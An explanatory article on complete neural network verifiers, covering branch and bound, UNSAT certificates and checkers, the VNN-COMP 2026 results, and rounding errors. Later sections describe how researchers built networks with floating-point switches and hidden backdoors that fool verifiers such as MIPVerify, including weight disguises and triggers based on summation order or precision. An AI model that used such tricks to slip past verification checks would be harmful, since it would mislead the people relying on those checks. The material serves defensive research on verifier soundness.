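# Checkable proofs from complete neural network verifiers

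## What does a complete verifier claim, and what would it take to check the claim?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A verifier is a program that decides whether a given network has a given property. In the usual form of the problem, every input that meets a precondition must lead to an output that meets a postcondition (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. More than a dozen verifiers exist, including Marabou, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has run since 2020.

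The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks take five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and choose one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The software's designers wrote nine properties for it, one of which requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Distances and speeds are real numbers, so infinitely many inputs fit that description and testing cannot cover them all. A verifier can still return a definite answer about all of them. But verifiers are complicated programs, and researchers have found errors in their results, so anyone who relies on the answer "the property holds" has reason to want evidence for it.

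### Networks, queries and answers

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a matrix $A$, a vector $b$ and an activation function $f$, which together turn an input vector $x$ into $f(Ax+b)$. In a ReLU network, the activation function is either the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, or the identity, which the output layer normally uses. A ReLU is active when its input $z$ is positive, and it then outputs $z$. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The rest of the network computes weighted sums, and the ReLUs let it compute functions that weighted sums alone cannot. For example, three ReLUs are enough to compute the larger of two numbers, because $\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$.

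A query consists of a network, an input region and a condition on the outputs that describes a violation. To check that something never happens, the user therefore asks whether it can happen. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users must do this negation by hand in VNN-LIB, the standard file format for the region and the condition. The network is stored in a separate file in the ONNX format. SAT (satisfiable) means that a violating input exists, so the property fails. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, so the property holds. Newcomers often confuse the two because SAT is the unwanted result.

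A verifier is sound if it never answers UNSAT when a violating input exists. It is complete if, given enough time and exact arithmetic, it always answers SAT or UNSAT correctly. Exact arithmetic uses fractions whose numerators and denominators can be any size, so nothing gets rounded, but most verifiers do not use it. Incomplete verifiers replace the full search with an approximation that takes less computation, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes, so they sometimes reach no verdict.

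### A query small enough to solve by hand

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, use a toy network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output. Write $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the values that enter the ReLUs and $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the values that leave them:

$$b_1=x_1-x_2,\qquad f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1),\qquad b_2=-2f_1,\qquad f_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(b_2),\qquad y=f_2.$$

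The input region is $x_1\in[2,3]$ and $x_2\in[-1,1]$. The violation is an output $y\in[0.25,\,0.5]$. (Their worked example adds bounds on $b_1$, $b_2$ and $f_1$, but the argument below works without them.)

Propagating the bounds through the network shows that the query is UNSAT. The smallest possible $x_1-x_2$ is $2-1=1$ and the largest is $3-(-1)=4$, so $b_1$ lies in $[1,4]$. The first ReLU is therefore active on the whole region, and $f_1$ also lies in $[1,4]$. Multiplying by $-2$ puts $b_2$ in $[-8,-2]$. The second ReLU is then inactive everywhere, so $f_2=0$ and $y=0$. Since this is below 0.25, no input in the region produces a violation.

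An even shorter proof uses the fact that a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This means $f_1\ge 0$, so $b_2\le 0$ and $y=0$ for every input, including those outside the region. One query can have many proofs of very different lengths, and which one a verifier finds depends on how it searches.

### How the search works

Real networks rarely give way to a single pass of interval arithmetic. What makes a complete search possible is that a ReLU has only two ways to behave, and each of them is linear. Bollig writes the relation between a ReLU's input $z$ and its output $v$ as a choice between two cases:

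$$(z\le 0\ \text{and}\ v=0)\quad\text{or}\quad(z>0\ \text{and}\ v=z).$$

Fixing a ReLU as active or inactive selects one side of the "or". A case split considers both choices, which divides the query into two smaller queries, and the original is UNSAT exactly when both of them are. Verifiers usually allow $z=0$ in both cases, which is harmless because the two formulas agree there. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, only linear equations and inequalities remain. With $n$ ReLUs there are at most $2^n$ combinations of phases, and the toy query has four.

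Linear programming handles what remains. A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, subject to linear constraints on its variables. Verifiers often need to know only whether any values satisfy the constraints. Algorithms can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. However, a linear program cannot express the ReLUs. Without them, the toy query has the solution $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$, $b_1=1$, $f_1=b_2=0$, $f_2=y=0.25$. This is not a violation, because a ReLU with input $b_1=1$ outputs 1, but here $f_1=0$. A verifier that gets such a spurious solution has to split on a ReLU and try again.

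The simplex method is a classic way to solve linear programs. It keeps a current value for every variable and a table of equations, the tableau, in which each row expresses one "basic" variable in terms of the non-basic ones. The values always satisfy the equations but may violate some bounds. At each step the method swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one and rewrites the rows, looking for values that satisfy every bound. It ends with either a solution or a row that shows none exists. For example, suppose the verifier has fixed the first ReLU of the toy query as inactive, which requires $b_1\le 0$. In the row $b_1=x_1-x_2$, $b_1$ is smallest when $x_1$ is at its lower bound, 2, and $x_2$ is at its upper bound, 1. That minimum is 1, so this case is impossible. The multipliers that combine the original constraints into such a row form a Farkas vector, which certificates usually use as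 evidence of impossibility.

The general scheme is branch and bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) states the property as $f(x)\ge 0$ for every $x$ in the region, which holds exactly when the minimum of $f$ over the region is at least 0. Finding that minimum is hard, but computing a lower bound on it takes much less work. If the lower bound is at least 0, the region contains no violation and the verifier closes the branch. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region or fixes a ReLU, then computes new, usually tighter bounds for the smaller cases. It stops when it has closed every branch or found a real violating input. The hand calculation for the toy query followed this scheme and needed no splits. On a hard query, the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and much of the work on verifiers goes into computing good bounds and choosing good splits.

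### Why SAT is easier to confirm than UNSAT

When a verifier answers SAT, it can print the violating input. Anyone can run the network on that input and check whether the output violates the property. If it does, a bug in the verifier's search doesn't matter. An UNSAT answer covers every point in the region, so no finite list of runs can establish it. A verifier can close a million branches correctly and one wrongly and still answer UNSAT, and nobody can detect the error from that answer alone.

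Complexity theory makes this asymmetry precise. A problem belongs to the class NP if each of its yes-answers has a certificate of polynomial size that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) agreed with the claim but found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof.

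To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate, but they gave no reason why this list of real numbers should have a short written form. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active ReLUs, which leaves the checker only a linear program to solve. The violating input also works as a certificate, because every SAT query has one of polynomial size. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove this in *Iterated Narrow Networks* and describe the result as classical. Fixing the ReLU phases that any violating input produces leaves a system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, and a solvable system of that kind always has a rational solution with polynomially many digits.

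The hardness half shows how a network can imitate logic. The starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of three-part "or" clauses. Each logical variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, each clause becomes a few neurons that output 1 when the clause is true, and the last neuron adds up the clauses. The difficulty is that an input might be 0.3, which is neither true nor false. The device that Katz and colleagues built to exclude such values let them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

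$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac12-x\right)+\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac12,$$

which equals 0 only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Requiring $z=0$ for every input, and a final sum equal to the number of clauses, gives a query that is SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Restricting the architecture does not remove the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with a single hidden layer, and Bournez and colleagues for networks only four neurons wide.

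Deciding that a query is UNSAT, meaning it has no violating input, is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have short certificates. If every UNSAT query had a polynomial-size certificate that a checker could confirm in polynomial time, the UNSAT problem would be in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to it, so all of coNP would be in NP, and by symmetry the two classes would be equal. Isac and colleagues draw this conclusion for neural network proofs, and Cook and Reckhow established the corresponding theorem for propositional logic in 1979. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) still treats NP versus coNP as an open question. A proof that the classes differ would also show that P ≠ NP, which was out of reach as of late November 2026, according to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the Computational Complexity blog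 about Anthropic's proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

This argument concerns the worst case over all queries, and the toy query shows that individual ones can have proofs a few lines long. Every UNSAT query also has a certificate, because one can list every combination of ReLU phases with evidence that each is impossible, though the list may be exponentially long. NP-completeness does not prove that the search must take exponential time. In October 2026 Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation in the same week. This does not yet help verifiers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

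### Certificates, checkers and the trusted base

A certificate for an UNSAT answer is a file the verifier writes so that another program, the checker, can confirm the answer without repeating the search. The checker reads the query and the certificate, then accepts or rejects. For the toy query, the file might contain the chain of bounds from the hand calculation, and the checker would redo each subtraction and multiplication and compare the last bound with 0.25. A verifier that had split on the ReLUs would instead write a proof tree, with a reason at each leaf why that case is impossible.

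A program that ignored the certificate and solved the query again would meet the definition, but it would only be a second verifier, as slow as the first and as likely to contain bugs. A checker must therefore be much simpler than the verifier, and its correctness must be easier to establish, whether by reading the code or by a machine-checked proof. Isac and colleagues argue that their checker is far simpler than a verifier because it mostly walks through a tree and adds up multiples of equations. It has no heuristics for choosing splits, and its arithmetic needs no division, which makes it less prone to numerical problems. They propose to treat the checker as trusted code.

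The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to prove its claim, and where nothing else in the process would catch a mistake. It includes the checker, the compiler that translated the checker, the computer that runs it, and the code that reads the network from its file. It also includes the query, since a correct proof about the wrong network or the wrong region is useless to the user. The verifier, usually the largest and most complex piece of software involved, is no longer part of the trusted base. Its developers can rewrite it for speed, and a new bug will at worst produce certificates that the checker rejects.

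A rejection carries much less information than an acceptance. The property may be false, or the verifier may have reached the right answer but written a faulty proof. The checker may also reject a valid certificate because it uses a step the checker does not support. This is inconvenient but not dangerous, whereas a checker must never accept a certificate for a query that has a violating input.

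## How often is a "property holds" answer wrong?

Nobody knows how often verifiers wrongly answer UNSAT, because a false answer looks the same as a true one until somebody finds a violating input. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, where many verifiers run on the same queries and sometimes return conflicting answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest edition, which had thirteen tools and a main track of 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks.

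### How the competition scores an answer

A correct answer, whether SAT or UNSAT, earns 10 points. An incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores zero. One mistake cancels fifteen correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times in 16.

That calculation assumes that somebody notices the mistake. For most queries the organisers do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample from the tool that answered SAT. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that answered UNSAT loses 150 points; if not, the tool that answered SAT loses them. This check always exposes a false SAT answer, but it exposes a false UNSAT answer only if another tool finds a valid counterexample before its time runs out. Otherwise the false UNSAT answer earns 10 points.

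The organisers also had to decide what makes a counterexample valid, which is difficult because computers round numbers. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by no more than a small fixed tolerance. For example, suppose a network outputs its input unchanged, the input region is $0\le x\le 1$, and the property is violated when $y\ge 1.00005$. The query is UNSAT, but with an input tolerance of 0.0001, $x=1.00005$ is accepted as a counterexample. One verifier could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct under the rules.

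In 2026 the organisers dropped the tolerance on inputs, so they would now reject $x=1.00005$. They kept a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ on outputs, but inputs that rely on it go into a separate class. In the example, $x=1$ belongs to this class because it lies inside the region and its output misses the violation by 0.00005. A tool that submits it gets its 10 points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise tools that answered UNSAT. Two opposite answers can still both earn points when the output is this close to the boundary, but a tolerance can no longer cause a correct proof to be counted as a mistake. Some borderline cases remain unsettled because the organisers run the network in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which itself rounds, and a different setup might classify the same input differently.

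### The 2026 results

Eight of the thirteen tools received penalties in the main track:

| Tool | Credited UNSAT answers | Credited SAT answers | Penalties | Benchmarks with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | all 17 on its entry list |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
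| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | Dist Shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had none.

Verifiers are penalized both for answering UNSAT when a violation exists and for answering SAT with a missing or invalid counterexample, so the penalties are not a count of false proofs. The second error is much less dangerous, because anyone who runs the input will notice it. Agate's 955 penalties are mostly or entirely of this kind. Its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and the results are consistent with that. Agate got no credit for any SAT answer. On safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers, it collected 661 penalties, and 662 of the queries there have violations.

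For the other tools, one can sometimes tell the two failures apart by the query's true answer. A penalty on an UNSAT query must come from a bad counterexample, since answering UNSAT would have been correct. All three of ACT's penalties on ACAS Xu are of this kind. A penalty on a SAT query could come from either failure, and most of the remaining penalties seem to be on SAT queries, including at least 58 of NeuralSAT's 86 on safeNLP.

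NeuralSAT's penalties may be due more to the new rule than to false proofs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same version of its code, which came second that year. Counterexamples slightly outside the input region would have passed in 2025 but failed in 2026. This explanation is a guess, and some of the 94 answers could still be false UNSATs even if it is right. NeuralSAT would have avoided the penalties and come third instead of fourth if it had answered "unknown" on those queries.

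Even without separating the failures by type, the counts put an upper limit on the share of UNSAT answers that were exposed as false. Excluding Agate, the tools received 180 penalties and credit for 12,948 UNSAT answers. If all 180 penalties were for false UNSAT answers, the share would be about 1.4 percent. For α,β-CROWN, the winner, it would be one in 1,983. These rates are low for research software, but they cover only the errors that a competitor exposed, and the same results contain good reasons to think that this is a weak test.

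### Wrong answers that nobody contradicts

SobolBox's UNSAT answers are not proofs, as its developer acknowledges. The program samples many inputs from the region, improves the most promising ones by local optimisation, and records the range of outputs it finds. If that range contains no violation, it answers UNSAT. The true range may be wider, so the answer is an educated guess. Yet SobolBox got credit for 204 UNSAT answers, including 115 of the 139 on ACAS Xu, and received only two penalties. A tool can therefore have few penalties under these rules without proving any of its UNSAT answers.

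A stranger result comes from the ViT benchmark, which has 200 queries about two small vision transformers. Its designers removed queries that a standard method could prove or where an attack with 1,000 restarts found a violation, so the remaining ones were hard both to prove and to refute. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT, which came tenth overall, answered UNSAT on all 200. On CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, ACT managed 35 against α,β-CROWN's 127. No tool found a violation in any ViT query, so ACT got full marks.

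ACT's score would be the same whether it has an unusually good method for transformers or its bounds on them are wrong. The benchmark's designers warn that, after their filtering, it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's designers instead deliberately kept a share of queries with known violations, around 18 percent, so that false UNSAT answers might be caught.

The ViT benchmark also calls for caution because the verifier Marabou, which placed third that year, was unsound on it, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Marabou computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which sometimes reported "infeasible", equivalent to UNSAT, on problems that were expected to have counterexamples. Marabou's developers learned of this from the competing α,β-CROWN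 team and were still looking for a fix when the report came out.

### Queries with known answers

A more direct way to test a verifier is to build queries with known answers. The 2026 competition had two benchmarks of this type.

SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino, encodes logical formulas as networks, much as the NP-hardness proof in the previous section does. Each query encodes a random 3-SAT formula with 2 to 100 variables, and 50 of the formulas are satisfiable and 50 are not. The network has one hidden layer and two outputs. $y_1\ge 1$ means that the formula is true, and $y_2>0$ means that some input lies strictly between 0 and 1. An input violates the property if $y_1\ge 1$ and $y_2\le 0$, so the query is SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

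α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 queries correctly. CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable queries, found 49 of the 50 violations and received a penalty on the remaining one. SuperSimple, a minimal verifier meant as a baseline, received 14 penalties. A tool can also avoid penalties by not answering. NNV and n2v found all 50 violations but proved none of the other 50 queries.

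The formulas make the right answers certain, but many tools find the violations easily. SoundnessBench tests the harder case, where a violation exists but the usual search misses it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it, following 2024 work by Xingjian Zhou and colleagues. It has 60 artificial queries on two networks, one plain and one residual, built from standard layers that most verifiers support. In some of the queries, the designers planted counterexamples meant to escape projected gradient descent, the standard attack. This attack starts from an input in the region, repeatedly nudges it in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region.

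The hiding worked, since SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples with this attack, found none. PyRAT found 7, NeuralSAT 13, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. Five tools each got credit for exactly 14 UNSAT answers, which suggests that the other 46 queries all have violations. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN, whose own team had proposed the benchmark, received one, its only penalty in the whole main track. Without it, the tool would have placed first on this benchmark. Vibecheck won instead, with 530 points to α,β-CROWN's 440, because it made no mistakes, though it found six fewer counterexamples.

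The organisers do not seem to have used the known answers for scoring yet, though Ladner and colleagues list this among the ideas for future editions. In 2026, a tool that wrongly answered UNSAT on an instance with a planted counterexample would have lost points only if another tool had found the counterexample, even though the designers knew where it was.

### Comparing runs with computed bounds

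Both benchmarks test only a verifier's final answer. In *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency* (2026), Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui propose also testing the intermediate steps, and ACT, which Sui co-develops, includes such a check. The check runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the values inside the network with the bounds the verifier computed for them. Sound bounds contain every value that can occur, so a single value outside them proves that the verifier has a bug.

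In the toy query of the previous section, the value $b_1=x_1-x_2$ lies between 1 and 4. Suppose a faulty verifier computes the bounds $[2,4]$. The input $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$ gives $b_1=1$, which falls outside these bounds and exposes the error. The verifier's final answer would still have been correct, because $b_1$ is positive under either set of bounds, so $b_2=-2b_1$ is negative and the output is 0. The method needs neither a violation nor a known answer, and it can find a bug before it produces a wrong verdict.

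Because this check relies on sampling, it can miss bounds that are wrong only in a small corner of the region. Comparing bounds also would not by itself reveal a mistake elsewhere in the search, such as a branch the verifier skipped. ACT includes this check and still made other kinds of errors. It received ten penalties, three of them for bad counterexamples on ACAS Xu.

### What a good test record is worth

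The question has become more pressing because some verifiers are now written with AI coding agents. Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and received no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people make by telling an AI agent what they want instead of writing the code themselves. It combines several existing techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers think may be new.

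Vibecheck has a better record on penalties than α,β-CROWN, which a large team has built on years of published research, so it would be hard to argue from these results that code written by an AI agent is less reliable. But a user relying on one of Vibecheck's 1,947 UNSAT answers has little evidence for it beyond the test record, which covers other queries, and nobody knows the correct answer to the user's own query. Bugs can depend on details that no test included. Marabou's problem appeared on networks with softmax and products of variables, so a thousand correct answers on plain ReLU networks would not have revealed it.

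Running a second verifier helps only to a degree, because the tools are not independent. SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN is built on, and Bright reimplements some of the same bound propagation techniques. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck all list Gurobi as a requirement for at least some problems. A flaw in a shared component could lead several tools to the same false answer, and the competition would count their agreement as success. Testing exposes a false UNSAT answer when somebody can find a violation, so the false answers that go undetected tend to be those where violations are rare and hard to find.

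Whether a person or an AI agent wrote the verifier, a certificate avoids the problem because it concerns the one query the user asked about. The competition's organisers are slowly moving in this direction. They want more rigorous soundness tests in future editions, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring verifiers to prove their UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal.

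## Can rounding errors make a verified property false?

Yes, rounding errors can make a verified property false in two ways. A verifier calculates with rounded numbers, so it may miss a violation. The deployed network also rounds, but the proof usually concerns an idealised network that computes with real numbers, so even a correct proof may describe outputs slightly different from the ones the system produces. In ordinarily trained networks, both effects are tiny and matter only when an output lies very close to the boundary of the property. However, someone who designs a network to exploit these effects can make the discrepancy as large as they like.

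Most of today's complete verifiers do not account for rounding errors in either the network or their own calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both.

### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number is a whole number of limited length times a power of two. The whole number has 53 binary digits in double precision, which most optimisation software uses, and 24 in single precision, which is common for neural networks. When a result does not fit, the computer rounds it to the nearest number that does. The error is normally at most one part in $2^{53}$ (about $10^{16}$) in double precision and one part in $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) in single precision.

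Double precision can represent every whole number up to $2^{53}$, but just above that only the even ones. The number $2^{53}+1$ lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to $2^{53}$. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) use this to show that the sum of $2^{53}$, 1 and 1 depends on the order of addition:

$$(2^{53}+1)+1=2^{53},\qquad (1+1)+2^{53}=2^{53}+2.$$

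Only the second result is correct. In the first, each 1 is too small to register when it arrives alone.

A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the network's definition doesn't specify the order in which to add them. GPUs split long sums among many processors and combine the partial results in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library. Two computers that both follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic can therefore get different outputs from the same network and input.

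### Breaking claims about trained networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's results. They chose MIPVerify, which turns a query into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and passes it to the commercial optimiser Gurobi. A MILP is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and here those variables record which ReLUs are active. The property was robustness, meaning no small change to an image's pixels changes the class the network assigns.

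They trained one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and each could change by up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

To find a case where the verifier's claim is only just true, the search starts from a test image that MIPVerify has declared robust. It dims the image to a point where the verifier still accepts it but would reject it if the brightness factor were reduced further by less than $10^{-7}$. It then uses the verifier to find the input near that image where the correct class has the smallest lead. Finally, it changes small patches of this input at random, by at most $2\times10^{-7}$ per pixel, and keeps any change that reduces the lead. If the network's actual output switches to another class while the input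 is still in the allowed region, the verifier's claim is false for that network.

Jia and Rinard ran the search on 32 images from each dataset against five ways of computing a convolution in the PyTorch library, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10, with at least one success against every implementation on each dataset. Of the 82 successes, 32 were against the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors. Many of the other searches failed because the verifier ran out of time, so the count probably understates how many of the claims rounding errors could make false.

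Users would encounter such failures much less often, because hardly any natural image lies within $10^{-7}$ of the point where robustness ends. The experiment also does not show whether rounding in Gurobi or in the network caused the failures. Gurobi calculated in double precision and the network in single precision, so some of the claims may have been true of the idealised network.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, did better on the same images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and for none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds are so loose that it can no longer prove robustness well before rounding errors become important. Complete verifiers are designed to eliminate this looseness, which makes them more vulnerable to rounding errors.

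Slack stops helping once the attacker can choose the weights. Verifiers merge a layer whose ReLUs are always active with the layer after it. The merged layer is equivalent to the two separate layers in exact arithmetic, but it rounds differently. Jia and Rinard exploited this difference by setting one neuron's bias so that its input could reach zero but never exceed it. CROWN proved that the neuron always stays off, but rounding in the real network pushed the input slightly above zero, which changed the predicted class in all five implementations.

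### Networks that deceive a verifier

A group at the University of Szeged took the malicious case further. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a switch out of the expression $\omega+1-\omega$, where $\omega$ is a huge number. The exact value is 1, but a computer that adds the 1 to $\omega$ before subtracting gets 0. Their simplest network takes one input $x$ between 0 and 1:

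$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12),\quad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-3A),\quad C=\mathrm{ReLU}(\omega B-\omega+1),\quad D=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2C).$$

The network chooses class 1 if $C\ge D$ and class 2 otherwise. When $x$ is at most 0.5, $A=0$ and $B=1$, so $C=1$, $D=0$ and the answer is class 1. When $x$ is noticeably larger than 0.5, $B$ falls below 1 and $\omega B-\omega$ becomes a huge negative number, so $C=0$, $D=1$ and the answer is class 2. If rounding loses the 1, $C=0$ for every input and the network appears to always choose class 2.

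The group used MIPVerify to check whether any input in the whole range gets a different class from $x=0.75$. The right answer is SAT, since every input below 0.5 gets a different class. They varied the slope (the 3 in the formula for $B$) and chose $\omega$ between $2^{54}$ and $2^{70}$, which gave 8,500 networks, and solved each query with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK. None of the solvers found a violation in any network. The deployed network added the bias of 1 last, so the bias was not lost to rounding. An attacker can arrange this order in deployment, but a MIPVerify user has little control over the order in which a commercial solver adds terms.

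A weight of $2^{54}$ would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network, so the group replaced it with a product of ordinary weights spread over extra layers. The typical weight is then about 6.5 with 20 extra layers, or 2.1 with 50. At $\omega=2^{54}$, between 92 and 99 percent of these disguised networks still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers, and at larger values of $\omega$ all of them did.

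Zombori and colleagues then used the switch to put a backdoor into an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05, the network reported the next digit, so that a 3 became a 4. The permitted change of 0.1 was enough to make that pixel brighter than 0.05 in every test image, so the network wasn't robust on any of them. MIPVerify found violations for only 4.38 percent of the images, the same as for the classifier without the backdoor.

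In less thorough trials, the same idea worked on other verifiers. Neurify declared all 1,000 backdoored examples safe, though infinite and undefined values among its bounds suggest that an ordinary bug may have contributed. Of 980 unsafe examples, nnenum declared 180 safe and RefinePoly declared 33 safe. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly, a bound propagation method that accounts for rounding, with an MILP solver that does not, and its result shows that one such component can make the whole verifier unsound. ReluVal, which uses interval methods, correctly found the violation in the simple network but could not process the classifier with the backdoor.

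Two standard attacks that search for violations did better than the verifier. One exposed the backdoor on more than 30 percent of the images and the other on more than 90 percent. But neither attack found the backdoor when a pattern in a three-by-three block replaced the single pixel.

The group's defence is to change every weight by a tiny random proportion, for example up to one part in a billion, before verification. This barely affects ordinary networks, and the MNIST classifier kept its accuracy. But the two copies of $\omega$ no longer cancel, and what remains is typically millions of times larger than the 1, so losing the 1 no longer matters. About half the time, the remainder is positive, the backdoor still works, and the verifier can now detect it. In such cases, MIPVerify exposed the backdoor on 98.3 percent of the test images with changes of one part in a billion, and on 75.85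 percent with changes of one part in a thousand.

In the other half of cases, the remainder is negative and the backdoor stops working. The verifier then correctly passes the altered network, but the original still contains the backdoor. The user must either repeat the test with new random changes or deploy the altered network. The defence also targets only this one trick, and Zombori and colleagues expected others to exist. They concluded that a reliable verifier must account for the number format and the order of operations in the deployed network.

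Both studies are several years old, and MIPVerify did not take part in VNN-COMP 2026. The leading verifiers have moved to bound propagation on GPUs, although several still use Gurobi for some problems. A few tools now control their own rounding. The next attack showed that this control protects the user only if the deployed network calculates in the same way.

### Backdoors triggered by the computer itself

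Two of the Szeged researchers, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, returned to the subject in 2025 with Attila Szász. They distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the idealised network, despite the verifier's own rounding. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, whatever order of operations and precision the computer uses.

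A correct bound on an exact sum can exclude the sum a computer outputs. For example, a verifier that bounds the sum of $2^{53}$, 1 and 1 by adding the ones first gets exactly $2^{53}+2$, with no rounding, and reports an interval that contains only this number. That is a perfect bound on the exact sum, but a computer that starts with $2^{53}$ rounds back to $2^{53}$ after adding each 1, so its output lies outside the interval.

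If an attacker subtracts $2^{53}$ at the end, the neuron outputs 2 on a computer that adds the small terms first and 0 on one that starts with the large term. A similar neuron can detect precision, because $2^{30}+1+1-2^{30}$, added from left to right, is 2 in double precision and 0 in single precision. The attacker can then design the rest of the network to behave well for one output and badly for the other. Murray writes that the three researchers planted backdoors that respond to the environment's summation order or arithmetic precision instead of a pattern in the input. They reported that the discrepancy misled every sound verifier they knew of.

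Making the verifier more accurate does not help, since the neuron's exact value is 2. Even removing all the verifier's rounding is not enough, as Murray showed by refuting certificates from a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions.

### Controlling the verifier's rounding

The usual remedy on the verifier's side is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Murray names PyRAT as a verifier that does this. If a verifier computes $(2^{53}+1)+1$ with outward rounding, the first addition gives the interval $[2^{53},\,2^{53}+2]$ and the second gives $[2^{53},\,2^{53}+4]$. The final interval is wider than necessary, but it contains the exact sum. It also contains the rounded result in either order, although outward rounding does not guarantee this in general, as the interval containing only $2^{53}+2$ shows.

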